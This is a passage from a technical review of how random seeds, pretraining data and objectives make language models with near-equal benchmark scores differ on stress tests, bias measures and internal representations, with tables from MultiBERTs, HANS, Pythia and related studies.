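On STS-B, the models' scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The team then ran its contrastive gender test on them, using many professions besides doctor. If a model has learned gender stereotypes, its similarity score for the woman minus its score for the man should rise with the percentage of the profession's workers who are women, according to US labour statistics. Across the models, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

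The second task was pronoun resolution, in which a model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used template sentences that identify one of the two people by profession. Grammar and meaning settle who the pronoun refers to, so its gender should make no difference. The correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among entirely different types of system, so changing the seed varied the correlation about as much as changing the type of system.

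Models with weak gender correlations were about as accurate as models with strong ones, so fitting the training data does not require a model to use these stereotypes. The fault is therefore due to underspecification and is not structural, as those terms were defined earlier.

The team also fine-tuned the five encoders on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on a set of stress tests that alter MNLI sentences, for instance by adding spelling errors or the meaningless phrase "and true is true". To separate the two seeds, they calculated an F statistic, which compares the variance between the five pretrainings with the variance within each:

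$$F = \frac{20 \times \text{variance of the five averages}}{\text{average variance among the 20 fine-tunings}}$$

If the pretraining seed made no difference, $F$ would be about 1. (Two of the paper's table captions invert the ratio, but the text and the reported p-values fit this version.) The share of the variance that comes from the pretraining seed can be estimated as $(F-1)/(F-1+20)$, and the table adds this estimate to the published figures. The last column gives the rank correlation with the held-out score, which would be 1 if the models came in the same order on both tests.

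| Measure | Range over 100 models | $F$ | Share due to pretraining seed | Rank correlation with held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B score | 0.87 to 0.90 | 5.7 | 19% | |
| STS-B gender correlation | 0.3 to 0.7 | 9.7 | 30% | 0.21 |
| Pronoun accuracy | 96.0% to 96.5% | 49.0 | 71% | |
| Pronoun gender correlation | 0.26 to 0.51 | 7.9 | 26% | 0.08 |
| MNLI, training genres | 83.4% to 84.4% | 1.7 | 3% | |
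| MNLI, other genres | 83.8% to 84.7% | 20.2 | 49% | 0.11 |
| HANS | | 5.0 | 16% | 0.07 |
| Numerical reasoning | | 12.0 | 36% | 0.18 |
| "And true is true" added | | 10.0 | 31% | 0.08 |
| Spelling errors added | | 25.1 | 55% | 0.40 |

The estimated shares of variance are rough because there were only five pretrainings. For the STS-B gender correlation, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 80%. The pretraining seed had no detectable effect on accuracy in MNLI's training genres, but it clearly affected results on every stress test in the table. An engineer who checked five newly pretrained encoders only on the usual MNLI test would conclude that they were interchangeable. The seed can also explain a large share of the variance when its effect is small. It explains most of the variance in pronoun accuracy, but that accuracy ranges over only half a percentage point.

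Choosing the model with the best MNLI score would hardly help on HANS, because the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.07. Noise in the measurements explains some of the weakness of these correlations. But if chance accounts for 60% of the variance in MNLI scores, as it might for McCoy's hundred copies of BERT-base, correcting for it would raise 0.07 only to about 0.11. The spelling test is an exception to the weak correlations, perhaps because it consists of ordinary MNLI pairs with small errors in them.

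The stress tests also correlated weakly with each other. HANS had a rank correlation of at most 0.2 with any other test. A model that avoids one shortcut may well use another, so a team that has screened its models on HANS knows little about how they handle negation or numbers.

D'Amour's team compared 20 fine-tunings of a single pretrained encoder on the profession sentences. The main pattern in their differences accounted for 22% of the variation, and the models at its extremes differed in how they handled stereotypes. Models at one end treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "carpenter", almost as contradictions, while models at the other end did not. All 20 models started from the same pretrained weights, so these differences came from fine-tuning alone.

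The five encoders already differed before any fine-tuning. The team tested them on StereoSet, in which a model fills a gap in a text by choosing between a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a nonsensical option. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, which differed in size, design and training data. The encoders varied less in how well they avoided nonsense, which is close to what pretraining rewards, than in how strongly they preferred stereotypes.

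### The 25 MultiBERTs

Five pretraining runs are too few to estimate a spread well. Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT-base 25 times, each time with new initial weights and a new order of the texts, and published all 25 encoders. They fine-tuned each encoder five times on each of eight GLUE tasks. On most tasks, the original BERT scored between the best and the worst of the 25.

They also counted how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer. The table turns their figures into disagreement rates.

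| Test | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| QQP | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| QNLI | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| MRPC | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| RTE | 25.7% | 27.0% |
| HANS, non-entailment half | 11.7% | 18.1% |

Models that share a pretraining run have a disagreement rate of 6.4% on MNLI, close to the 6.9% among McCoy's hundred copies. Changing the pretraining seed as well raises disagreement by about half, both on MNLI and on the non-entailment examples in HANS. Accuracy on those HANS examples varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

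The random-feature theorem suggested that pretraining seeds would matter more than fine-tuning seeds. The table supports a weaker version of this. Separately pretrained models do disagree more, but on MNLI and HANS, models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed disagree about two-thirds as much, even though they start from the same pretrained weights and are fine-tuned for only an hour.

The balance is different when the encoder stays frozen. In an experiment mainly about reducing gender bias, Sellam's team trained a small two-layer network to resolve pronouns using embeddings from each of the 25 encoders, five times per encoder. Accuracy on 720 template sentences varied little, with a mean of 62.6% and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the correlation between the systems' gender bias and labour statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

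The team checked whether this could come from the small network's own random choices. The encoders' average correlations, each taken over five runs, had a standard deviation of 0.11. When the team instead averaged random groups of five runs, regardless of encoder, the standard deviation was only 0.05. Even allowing for rounding, these figures imply that the pretraining seed accounts for at least two-thirds of the variance between single runs. This is expected with a frozen encoder, since the network can only use what pretraining has put into the embeddings.

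The team then trained 25 more pronoun systems for each of five encoders. The results for four of them moved closer together, so part of their earlier difference had been due to chance. The fifth still stood out, with an average correlation of 0.571, compared with 0.368 for the encoder the team tested it against. This difference remained significant (p = 0.009) under the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that accounts for the limited number of professions as well as for the seeds.

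### The original BERT as one draw among many

Sellam and colleagues found no single length of training that reproduced the original BERT's scores on both GLUE and SQuAD, a question-answering test. Encoders trained for one million steps, as in Devlin's recipe, matched the original on SQuAD but scored lower on GLUE. After two million steps, they matched it on GLUE and did clearly better on SQuAD, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 2.9 points for the lead on SQuAD's second version.

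The team published the encoders trained for two million steps because they were better overall, though the extra million steps did not help on every task. Across the five encoders available in both versions, average MNLI accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, a statistically significant gain. RTE accuracy rose from 64.4% to 65.5%, which could have been chance, and MRPC scores hardly changed.

Chance might explain part of the mismatch, but the recipes also differed. Google's exact training text was no longer available, so the team used a later collection made in the same way. They also used sequences of 512 tokens throughout, whereas Devlin's team used 128 for the first 90% of training, so each step covered about three times as much text on average. The public BERT weights, which researchers used in most of the repeated fine-tuning experiments, come from a single pretraining run that nobody can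 now repeat exactly. McCoy's results all come from fine-tuning that one encoder, and another pretraining run could have shifted the whole range of HANS scores up or down.

Text generators show a similar pattern of stable scores and unstable answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs in *PolyPythias*, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, but two runs' answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular choices, that would mean different answers to about three questions in eight. However, models this small get many questions wrong, and two runs can disagree by choosing different wrong answers. Two runs of the largest model had outlying accuracy, and they were the only two whose training loss had suddenly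 jumped.

The generators' scores on gender-bias tests also varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal's team suspected the tests were unreliable, since some are small or have poorly written items. The same doubt applies to any bias score based on a few dozen professions. It is less serious for the MultiBERTs, where one encoder still stood out after many more runs and an analysis that explicitly allowed for the small number of professions.

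### General and clinical text

Engineers choosing between published encoders face larger differences than a change of random seed, because the encoders may have been pretrained on different texts, with different objectives, or for different lengths of time. In most comparisons of these pretraining regimes, researchers pretrained each encoder only once, so any difference between two regimes includes chance variation from the two pretraining seeds.

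*Diagnosing Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) compared five encoders, each with about 110 million parameters. BERT and TNLR were pretrained on general text. BioBERT is BERT pretrained further on the abstracts of biomedical papers, and Clinical BioBERT is BioBERT pretrained further on hospital notes. PubMedBERT was pretrained only on biomedical abstracts and has its own medical vocabulary.

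The team fine-tuned them on 2,907 pathology reports from men who had surgery for prostate cancer in San Francisco. One task was to extract the primary Gleason grade, which describes how abnormal the most common pattern of cancer cells looks. Of these grades, 67% were grade 3, 30% were grade 4 and only 3% were grade 5. The other tasks were to extract the secondary grade and to determine whether cancer had reached the edge of the removed tissue and whether it had spread to the seminal vesicles. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false detections, with the spread over three runs.

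| Encoder | Pretraining text | Primary grade | Secondary grade | Tissue edge | Seminal vesicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General | 0.86 ± 0.16 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| TNLR | General | 0.76 ± 0.18 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.01 |
| BioBERT | General, then biomedical | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Clinical BioBERT | General, then biomedical and clinical | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.01 |
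| PubMedBERT | Biomedical only | 0.77 ± 0.12 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.01 |

On three tasks, the choice of pretraining text made almost no difference. On the primary grade, the two encoders with mixed pretraining did best. PubMedBERT did well on the common grades but poorly on the rare one. The team concludes that medical text helps most when the encoder is also pretrained on general text, which makes it less likely to overfit to a few rare examples.

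The evidence for that explanation is weak. Fewer than 90 reports in the collection had grade 5, and with three runs per encoder and a spread above 0.1, several of the gaps could be due to the fine-tuning seed. A second experiment, which varied the label balance in samples of MedNLI, a medical inference dataset, gives the explanation some support. PubMedBERT could beat Clinical BioBERT when the labels were balanced, but lost to it when one label was as rare as grade 5. An engineer who tested both encoders only on balanced data could have picked the one that would do worse in use.

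The team also trained a linear classifier on each frozen encoder, as in the margin calculation. PubMedBERT had the highest score on the primary grade, 0.39, although it had been second from last after full fine-tuning. TNLR averaged 0.38 across the four tasks, below the 0.42 of a BERT with random weights, but had the best score on the secondary grade after fine-tuning. Tests of the frozen embeddings would therefore have predicted poorly how the models perform after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings too much. The margin calculation does not account for this change.

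### Predicting hidden words or the next word

BERT was trained to predict hidden words, whereas text generators are trained to predict each word from the words before it. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2025) compared these objectives in 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. The main models were all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The study included more than 15,000 fine-tuning runs, with six learning rates and five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. During fine-tuning, every model could use the context on both sides of a word.

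Hidden-word pretraining generally gave better results than next-word pretraining, especially on sentence classification and question answering. Next-word pretraining matched it on labelling individual tokens, for example as names, and was ahead early in training. Hidden-word pretraining overtook it on classification and question answering after about 10,000 of the 42,000 steps. The team tried hiding four different proportions of the words, from 20% to 50%, and the best proportion depended on the task and the size of the model.

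Models pretrained on next-word prediction were less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning. Part of the sensitivity to hyperparameters therefore comes from pretraining, so an engineer can't judge it from the fine-tuning recipe alone. The experiments measured sensitivity only with ordinary test scores, so we don't know whether these models also behave more consistently on stress tests.

With a fixed amount of computing, combining the objectives worked best. Models that spent the first quarter of their training predicting the next word and the rest predicting hidden words reliably beat models that predicted hidden words throughout. A finished next-word model that was then trained on hidden words for 22,000 steps also did better overall than a hidden-word model that had simply trained for longer.

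In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They trained pairs of encoders and generators with 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens, using the same data and nearly the same recipe for both. They then trained each model for another 50 billion tokens on its counterpart's objective. The converted generators did not catch up with the encoders. On MNLI, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a converted generator with 1 billion.

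The length of the second stage relative to the first may explain the difference. Gisserot-Boukhlef's 22,000 extra steps come to about 52 billion tokens, roughly half of the 100 billion used in pretraining. Weller's second stage used almost the same number of tokens, but this was only 2.5% of the 2 trillion used in pretraining. Weller's team also used a variant of the hidden-word objective in the second stage. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) compares the two results and notes that neither team analysed why switching objectives helps when it does.

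These comparisons repeat the fine-tuning but not the pretraining. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues calculate confidence intervals over five fine-tuning seeds. In a few cases, a smaller model outscored a larger one, which they attribute to variation between pretraining runs, noting that the differences were not significant. Differences of similar size between two objectives should be interpreted with the same caution.

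### Design against data

When a new encoder beats an old one, its developers have usually changed both the design and the training text. Warner's team reported that ModernBERT did better than DeBERTaV3 on several benchmarks but did not publish ModernBERT's training data. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) separated the effect of design from that of data by training a French ModernBERT on the same 275 billion tokens that they had used for earlier French encoders with the DeBERTaV3 and RoBERTa designs. They trained a second ModernBERT on a larger collection that they had filtered for quality. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five fine-tuning seeds.

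| Design | Pretraining text | Question answering (F1) | Finding names (F1) | Inference (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Shared | 80.4 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 1.0 | 81.8 ± 0.6 |
| DeBERTaV3 | Shared | 83.0 ± 0.2 | 93.4 ± 0.6 | 84.8 ± 0.5 |
| ModernBERT | Shared | 81.3 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 83.3 ± 0.3 |
| ModernBERT | Filtered | 81.1 ± 0.3 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 83.7 ± 0.7 |

With the same training text, DeBERTaV3's design, including its pretraining objective of detecting swapped tokens, outperformed ModernBERT's on all five tasks tested. It did so after one pass through the text, while ModernBERT made more than three. ModernBERT was faster, processing a trillion tokens in 1,300 GPU-hours, while the DeBERTaV3 model took 2,700 GPU-hours to process about a quarter as many.

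Better pretraining text made ModernBERT learn faster but changed its final scores by no more than 0.6 points in either direction. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the French benchmarks may be too easy to show further improvement. Another possible explanation is underspecification, meaning that the two encoders differ on inputs the benchmarks don't include. Antoun and colleagues ran no stress tests that could distinguish between these explanations.

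Each design was pretrained only once. In D'Amour's experiment, a hundred models from five pretraining runs scored within about one point of each other on MNLI, so DeBERTaV3's 1.5-point lead on French inference is probably more than luck, but its 0.3-point lead on paraphrases could easily be luck.

ModernBERT was also harder to fine-tune. On question answering, some of its runs failed to converge, which did not happen with the older designs, and its final version was particularly sensitive to the learning rate. Fine-tuning settings that worked for an older encoder may therefore not work for ModernBERT.

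### When more pretraining reverses a ranking

Okada and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining can matter more than the type of model for sentence embeddings. They compared encoders with text generators in Japanese and English, at two sizes. They trained one encoder and one generator from scratch for each combination of language and size, on about 10 or 20 billion tokens, and also adapted a published generator pretrained on about 10 trillion. They then trained all the models in the same way to produce sentence embeddings. The table gives average scores over five kinds of task, including search, similarity and classification.

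| Language and size | Encoder from scratch | Generator from scratch | Generator with 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5 billion parameters | 62.1 | 57.1 | 62.8 |
| Japanese, 1 billion | 63.5 | 61.5 | 66.4 |
| English, 0.5 billion | 53.7 | 52.1 | 56.5 |
| English, 1 billion | 54.8 | 52.9 | 57.6 |

The encoder outperformed the generator in all four settings when they had equal pretraining, but the result reversed in all four when the generator was pretrained on 500 to 1,000 times as much text. A leaderboard of published models would rank the generators higher, and a reader might wrongly attribute this to their design.

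Among the smaller Japanese models, the encoder still scored 61.1 on search, against 55.5 for the heavily pretrained generator, so a company building a search engine would have picked the wrong model if it had relied on the average. The amount of pretraining text doesn't fully explain the results, because another generator pretrained on only 100 billion tokens did about as well as one pretrained on 18 trillion. Okada's team did not control every detail of the designs, such as how much of the text each layer can use. They also had no encoder pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which type would do better at that scale.

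### Six encoders with nearly the same result

Different pretraining does not always lead to different results. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) presents a method for detecting when a chatbot's answer is likely to be wrong. The researchers ask the chatbot the same question 20 times and use a sentence encoder to measure how far the answers agree. Ordinary encoders are bad at this because they respond to topic and wording. When the researchers changed only the key fact in correct answers, as in "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid", an ordinary encoder gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91.

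The team therefore fine-tuned the encoder on groups of three answers to the same question, two correct and one incorrect, until it placed the correct ones closer together. They repeated this with six published encoders that differed in size and pretraining, keeping everything else the same. They measured success by AUROC (the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one), averaged over 18 combinations of chatbot and dataset.

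After fine-tuning, the six encoders scored between 0.750 and 0.759. The weakest now scored higher than the best had before fine-tuning, and their order had changed, so an engineer could not have predicted the best one from the original encoders. Scores also varied little with the hyperparameters, staying between 0.749 and 0.765 when the team changed the learning rate and the margin that training enforces between right and wrong answers.

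Hoche and colleagues trained the encoders on one chatbot's answers to one set of questions, then tested them on other chatbots and other questions, some about images. This is a harder test than an ordinary held-out one. The six encoders had similar average scores, but the team did not report how often they gave different verdicts on the same answer. Similar averages don't rule out such differences, since models with nearly equal scores on MNLI disagreed on up to a tenth of the pairs.

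The training data may explain why the encoders ended up so close. The incorrect answer in each group shared its topic, and often its wording, with the correct ones, so an encoder could not use topic or wording to tell them apart. MNLI has almost no such disagreement cases. When the team replaced these incorrect answers with answers to unrelated questions, the AUROC of its main encoder fell from 0.759 to 0.705. The team did not repeat this comparison with the other five encoders, which would have shown whether encoders with different pretraining diverge when the training data allows a shortcut.

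## Experiments on models' internal representations

Repeated training shows that models with equal scores can behave differently, but it doesn't show what differs inside them. To find out, researchers study the models' representations, the vectors that the layers compute for a text before the model produces its output. Some compare the representations of two models, and others change a representation and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

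### 278 pretrainings of one small model

Nobody knows what the right representation of an English sentence would be, so it is hard to judge whether an encoder has learned a good one. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, avoided this problem by inventing a world of 5,175 cities with known positions on a map. Their pretraining text consists of geometric statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The text never gives the cities' coordinates, so a model has to infer the map.

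They pretrained a six-layer text generator 278 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each training example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The held-out test followed the same rule, but the stress test combined cities from both groups. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

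The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, and the median model got 89% on the held-out test. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%, and 216 stayed at or below 20.5%, which Yang and Park treat as a failure to generalize. They set that threshold just above the best score of models whose pretraining text never related the two groups of cities. Each score is the model's highest at any point in fine-tuning, so all the scores are biased upward.

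Small differences in loss do not explain the range. Yang and Park also fine-tuned each model from the point where its loss first reached a shared value, which they could do for 266 runs. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%, and the results had a 0.84 correlation with those of the finished runs.

They fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each to compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance, but this figure is inflated because they had picked the seven models to range from bad to very good. With 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tunings each, the share was 73.6%, still far more than the 16% estimated for HANS from D'Amour's five pretrainings of BERT-large. But the standard deviation between the 43 models was only 3.6 points, because most of them generalized poorly regardless of the fine-tuning seed.

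Yang and Park also pretrained 90 models that each combined one run's initial weights with another run's data order. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights performed with other data orders, or how well its data order performed with other initial weights. Dodge's group had found similar results when fine-tuning on small tasks.

Training can erase some effects of the starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of image classifiers' initial weights. With plain stochastic gradient descent, held-out accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on this scale, although the models fitted at least 99.5% of their training data. With Adam, accuracy varied by only 4.3 percentage points. Yang and Park used a version of Adam and still found that the seed mattered, so an optimizer that erases the effect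 of the weights' scale may preserve the effect of their particular values.

### Supplying or copying a representation

Yang and Park changed the representation directly to test whether it causes the difference. The table gives accuracy on the mixed questions. Each of the last two rows shows results for two models that had generalized badly.

| Intervention | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| True coordinates supplied | 17% | 90% |
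| Shuffled coordinates supplied | 17% | 17% |
| Good model's behaviour copied | 10% and 8% | 7% and 7% |
| Good model's representation copied | 10% and 8% | 28% and 27% |

In the first experiment, the software turned each city's coordinates into a vector and added it to the city's representation at every layer after the first, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The mixed questions require a single map of both groups, and the coordinates provide one, so the large gain in accuracy is not surprising. As a control, a shuffled version gave each city another city's coordinates, which still distinguished it from other cities but put it in the wrong place. Accuracy did not improve, so the gain in the original version came from the map.

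Copying a representation took two steps. Yang and Park first continued the poor model's pretraining with an extra penalty,

$$\lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}}) \rVert^2$$

where $h_5$ is the vector after the fifth layer, $\theta$ stands for the poor model's weights, and the teacher is one of the best of the 278 models. They then fine-tuned the poor model with the penalty still in place. To copy behaviour instead, they trained the poor model to match the teacher's probabilities for the next character. This brought its predictions closer to the teacher's without improving its generalization, even when they made the penalty five times as strong. The two models already agreed on the most likely next character 81% of the time, so the pretraining text may have offered few chances to learn what the teacher did differently.

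The second step was essential. When Yang and Park removed the penalty before fine-tuning, the two models finished at 13% and 10%. The experiment therefore shows that a good representation helps if something preserves it during fine-tuning. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's title, that the representation formed in pretraining determines the outcome.

Yang and Park also copied 274 models ("teachers"), one at a time, into the same poor model. Every teacher, including the bad ones, raised the poor model's score, so part of the gain comes from having any teacher at all. Teachers that generalized better under fine-tuning that restricted changes to their representations produced larger gains (the correlation was 0.70). In a smaller experiment with 29 teachers, the gain did not increase with the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning (the correlation was −0.21).

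Yang and Park repeated the copying on Pythia, the family of text generators that van der Wal's team compared across seeds. They taught the models which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. They then fine-tuned the models to name the country of 240 of these people and tested them on the other 160. The worst of the ten models with 160 million parameters scored 22.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 25.6% when a penalty kept its representation close to the original, and 40.3% when the penalty instead pulled it towards the tenth of a strong model's 12 layers. Copying the second layer did not improve accuracy. At 410 million parameters, copying layers 20 or 22 of 24 also worked. In 22 of 24 comparisons, every run with a strong model as teacher beat every control run.

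These experiments used only teachers that had done well under restricted fine-tuning, so they do not show that a weak teacher would have helped less. One of the two larger teachers had scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, no better than one of the models it improved. The facts were also synthetic, and all the models were text generators. The MultiBERTs would allow the same experiment on encoders, but Yang and Park did not include them.

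### When pretraining runs drift apart

Pythia's developers saved its weights at many points in pretraining, so researchers can see when runs with different seeds begin to differ. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They measured the KL divergence between two runs' next-token probabilities, averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases of pretraining.

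| Pretraining steps | What the models do | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Give every token about the same probability | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Learn how common each token is, ignoring context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Begin to use the context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Make better use of earlier text | Falls slowly in larger models |

The loss falls throughout, even while the divergence between the runs rises. This can happen because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct word, so it can fall while the runs come to favor different wrong words. Suppose two runs assign probabilities to three words. Early on, both give the correct word 20% and each wrong word 40%, so their loss is 1.61 and the divergence between them is zero. Later, both give the correct word 60%, but one run gives the two wrong words 30% and 10%, while the other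 gives them 10% and 30%. Both losses have fallen to 0.51, and the divergence has risen to 0.22.

Runs differ most on rare words and on content words such as nouns and verbs. For rare words, they end up further apart than they were before training. Underspecification is the likely explanation, though Fehlauer and colleagues did not test it directly. A word like "the" appears in so many training examples that every run learns to predict it in nearly the same way, whereas a rare noun appears too seldom to rule out many alternatives, and mistakes on it add little to the average loss. Runs of the smallest models never converged again, even on average, so more capacity seems to help runs converge on similar predictions.

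The team found a similar rise and slow fall in the MultiBERTs, but could not observe the first two phases because Sellam's group saved no checkpoints between the start of training and step 20,000. Rare vocabulary would therefore be a sensible place to look for differences between encoders. It probably does not explain the results on HANS, because the sentences in HANS use common words such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "actor".

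### Straight lines between copies of BERT

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared the hundred copies of BERT from McCoy and colleagues by mixing their weights. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two copies, the mixture is

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two copies. Changing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives a straight line of models from B to A, and the team measured the loss of each on 512 MNLI pairs. If the loss $L$ rises along the way, there is a barrier between the two copies. Its height is

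$$\max_\alpha\,\big[\,L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\,\big]$$

For example, if the copies have losses of 0.50 and 0.54 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.72, the barrier at that point is 0.72 − 0.52 = 0.20. Loss can dip along the line before it rises, which would hide part of the barrier. Juneja's team therefore used the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line.

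The team grouped the copies by this measure and found two clusters. Barriers were low between copies in the same cluster and higher between copies in different clusters. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 88 | 12 |
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% ± 0.2 | 83.9% ± 0.2 |
| HANS, non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap | 30.1% ± 11.0 | 9.6% ± 3.3 |

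The best copy in the smaller cluster got only about 16% of these HANS pairs right. But based on the figures in the table, cluster membership explains only about 30% of the variance on HANS, and nearly all the rest is within the larger cluster.

Copies in the smaller cluster, however, tend to do better than those in the larger cluster on the HANS pairs that test the constituent shortcut. Juneja and colleagues suggest that copies in the larger cluster have learned to recognize complete grammatical units, which helps them with word order but also lets them use this shortcut. Copies in the smaller cluster treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words. An engineer who screened models only on the constituent pairs would tend to choose those that fail on lexical overlap.

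The clusters also differ on the held-out test. Their half-point gap on MNLI is 2.5 times the larger cluster's standard deviation, compared with 1.9 times for the gap on HANS. Among 100 copies fine-tuned on QQP, two clusters again differed more clearly on held-out data than on the PAWS stress test. The barriers may therefore partly reflect a model's general accuracy. The team measured the barriers and the held-out accuracy on the same validation data, which could exaggerate the connection between them. However, barriers measured on the training data also predicted HANS accuracy.

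Longer fine-tuning moved some QQP copies near the boundary into the larger cluster, but copies near the centre of the smaller cluster became more firmly part of it. The extra epochs that raised average HANS accuracy in Tu's experiments might therefore do little to improve some individual copies.

The pattern is less clear in other models and tasks. On CoLA, only one of 48 copies stood apart, and it generalized better than the rest. RoBERTa did better on HANS and formed no clear clusters, though the barriers between its copies were about as high as BERT's. Training BERT's classifier head alone before fine-tuning the whole model greatly reduced the barriers. Juneja's team also connected copies from the two clusters by a curved path with nearly constant loss, so the barrier is only on the straight line between them.

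A barrier between two models does not always mean that they behave differently. Reordering a network's internal dimensions leaves its answers unchanged, but averaging the reordered weights with the originals can produce a useless model. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that aligning two models to account for such symmetries before averaging can reduce or remove the barrier. This matters less for copies fine-tuned from one encoder. Juneja's group tried to realign the parts of each attention head and found that they already matched. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models with a common starting point connect much more easily than independently trained ones. For two separately pretrained encoders, a barrier measured without alignment would be very weak evidence that they behave differently.

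### Where the copies differ

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference within the network. They took the ten copies with the best lexical overlap scores on HANS and the ten with the worst, then joined the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another. Joining copies in the lower layers barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. When the copy supplying the lower layers contributed more than three quarters of all layers, accuracy dropped significantly if a good copy was joined to a bad one, but barely dropped if both were good or both were bad. The copies therefore seem to process a sentence in much the same way through most of the encoder and diverge in the last few layers. The study left out the 80 copies in between, which may not form such distinct groups.

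Another way to compare two models is to measure the distance between their vectors for the same texts. The dimensions of two models need not correspond, so Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, included a measure that first rotates one set of vectors $A$ to fit the other set $B$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_{R}\,\lVert B - RA\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{with } R^\top R = I$$

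The distance between two models' representations is the difference that remains after the best rotation $R$ aligns them. One experiment compared a hundred copies of BERT by measuring each copy's distance from the one with the highest HANS accuracy, using only MNLI sentences. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in HANS accuracy was 0.55. Two other measures of distance gave correlations of 0.46 and 0.57.

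The same measures did much worse on 100 smaller BERT models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The correlations were 0.20 to 0.24 on a stress test about antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on one about numbers. The additional pretraining seeds may not be the only reason, because the tests were also different and the scores varied less. Even with the stronger result, evaluators would still need the stress test, because Ding and colleagues needed HANS scores to choose the reference copy for their measurements.

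### Probes as predictors of generalization

A probe is a simple model trained to read one piece of information from another model's vectors. It takes little compute and can run before fine-tuning. Yang and Park gave their pretrained models questions from the new angle task and fitted a linear probe to predict the answers from the models' vectors. The table compares this probe with two ordinary scores as predictors of accuracy on the mixed questions. A good model is one of the 15 that reached 30%, and a randomly chosen tenth of the models would include one or two of them.

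| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy on mixed questions | Good models in the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | −0.41 | 2 of 27 |
| Probe before fine-tuning | 0.32 | 7 of 27 |
| Held-out accuracy after fine-tuning | 0.51 | Not reported |

Across all 278 models, the held-out score was the best of the three predictors, but it accounted for only about a quarter of the variance. The probe missed more than half of the good models. It found more of them than the pretraining loss did, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Simple geometric summaries of the representations did worse still, with correlations of at most 0.16.

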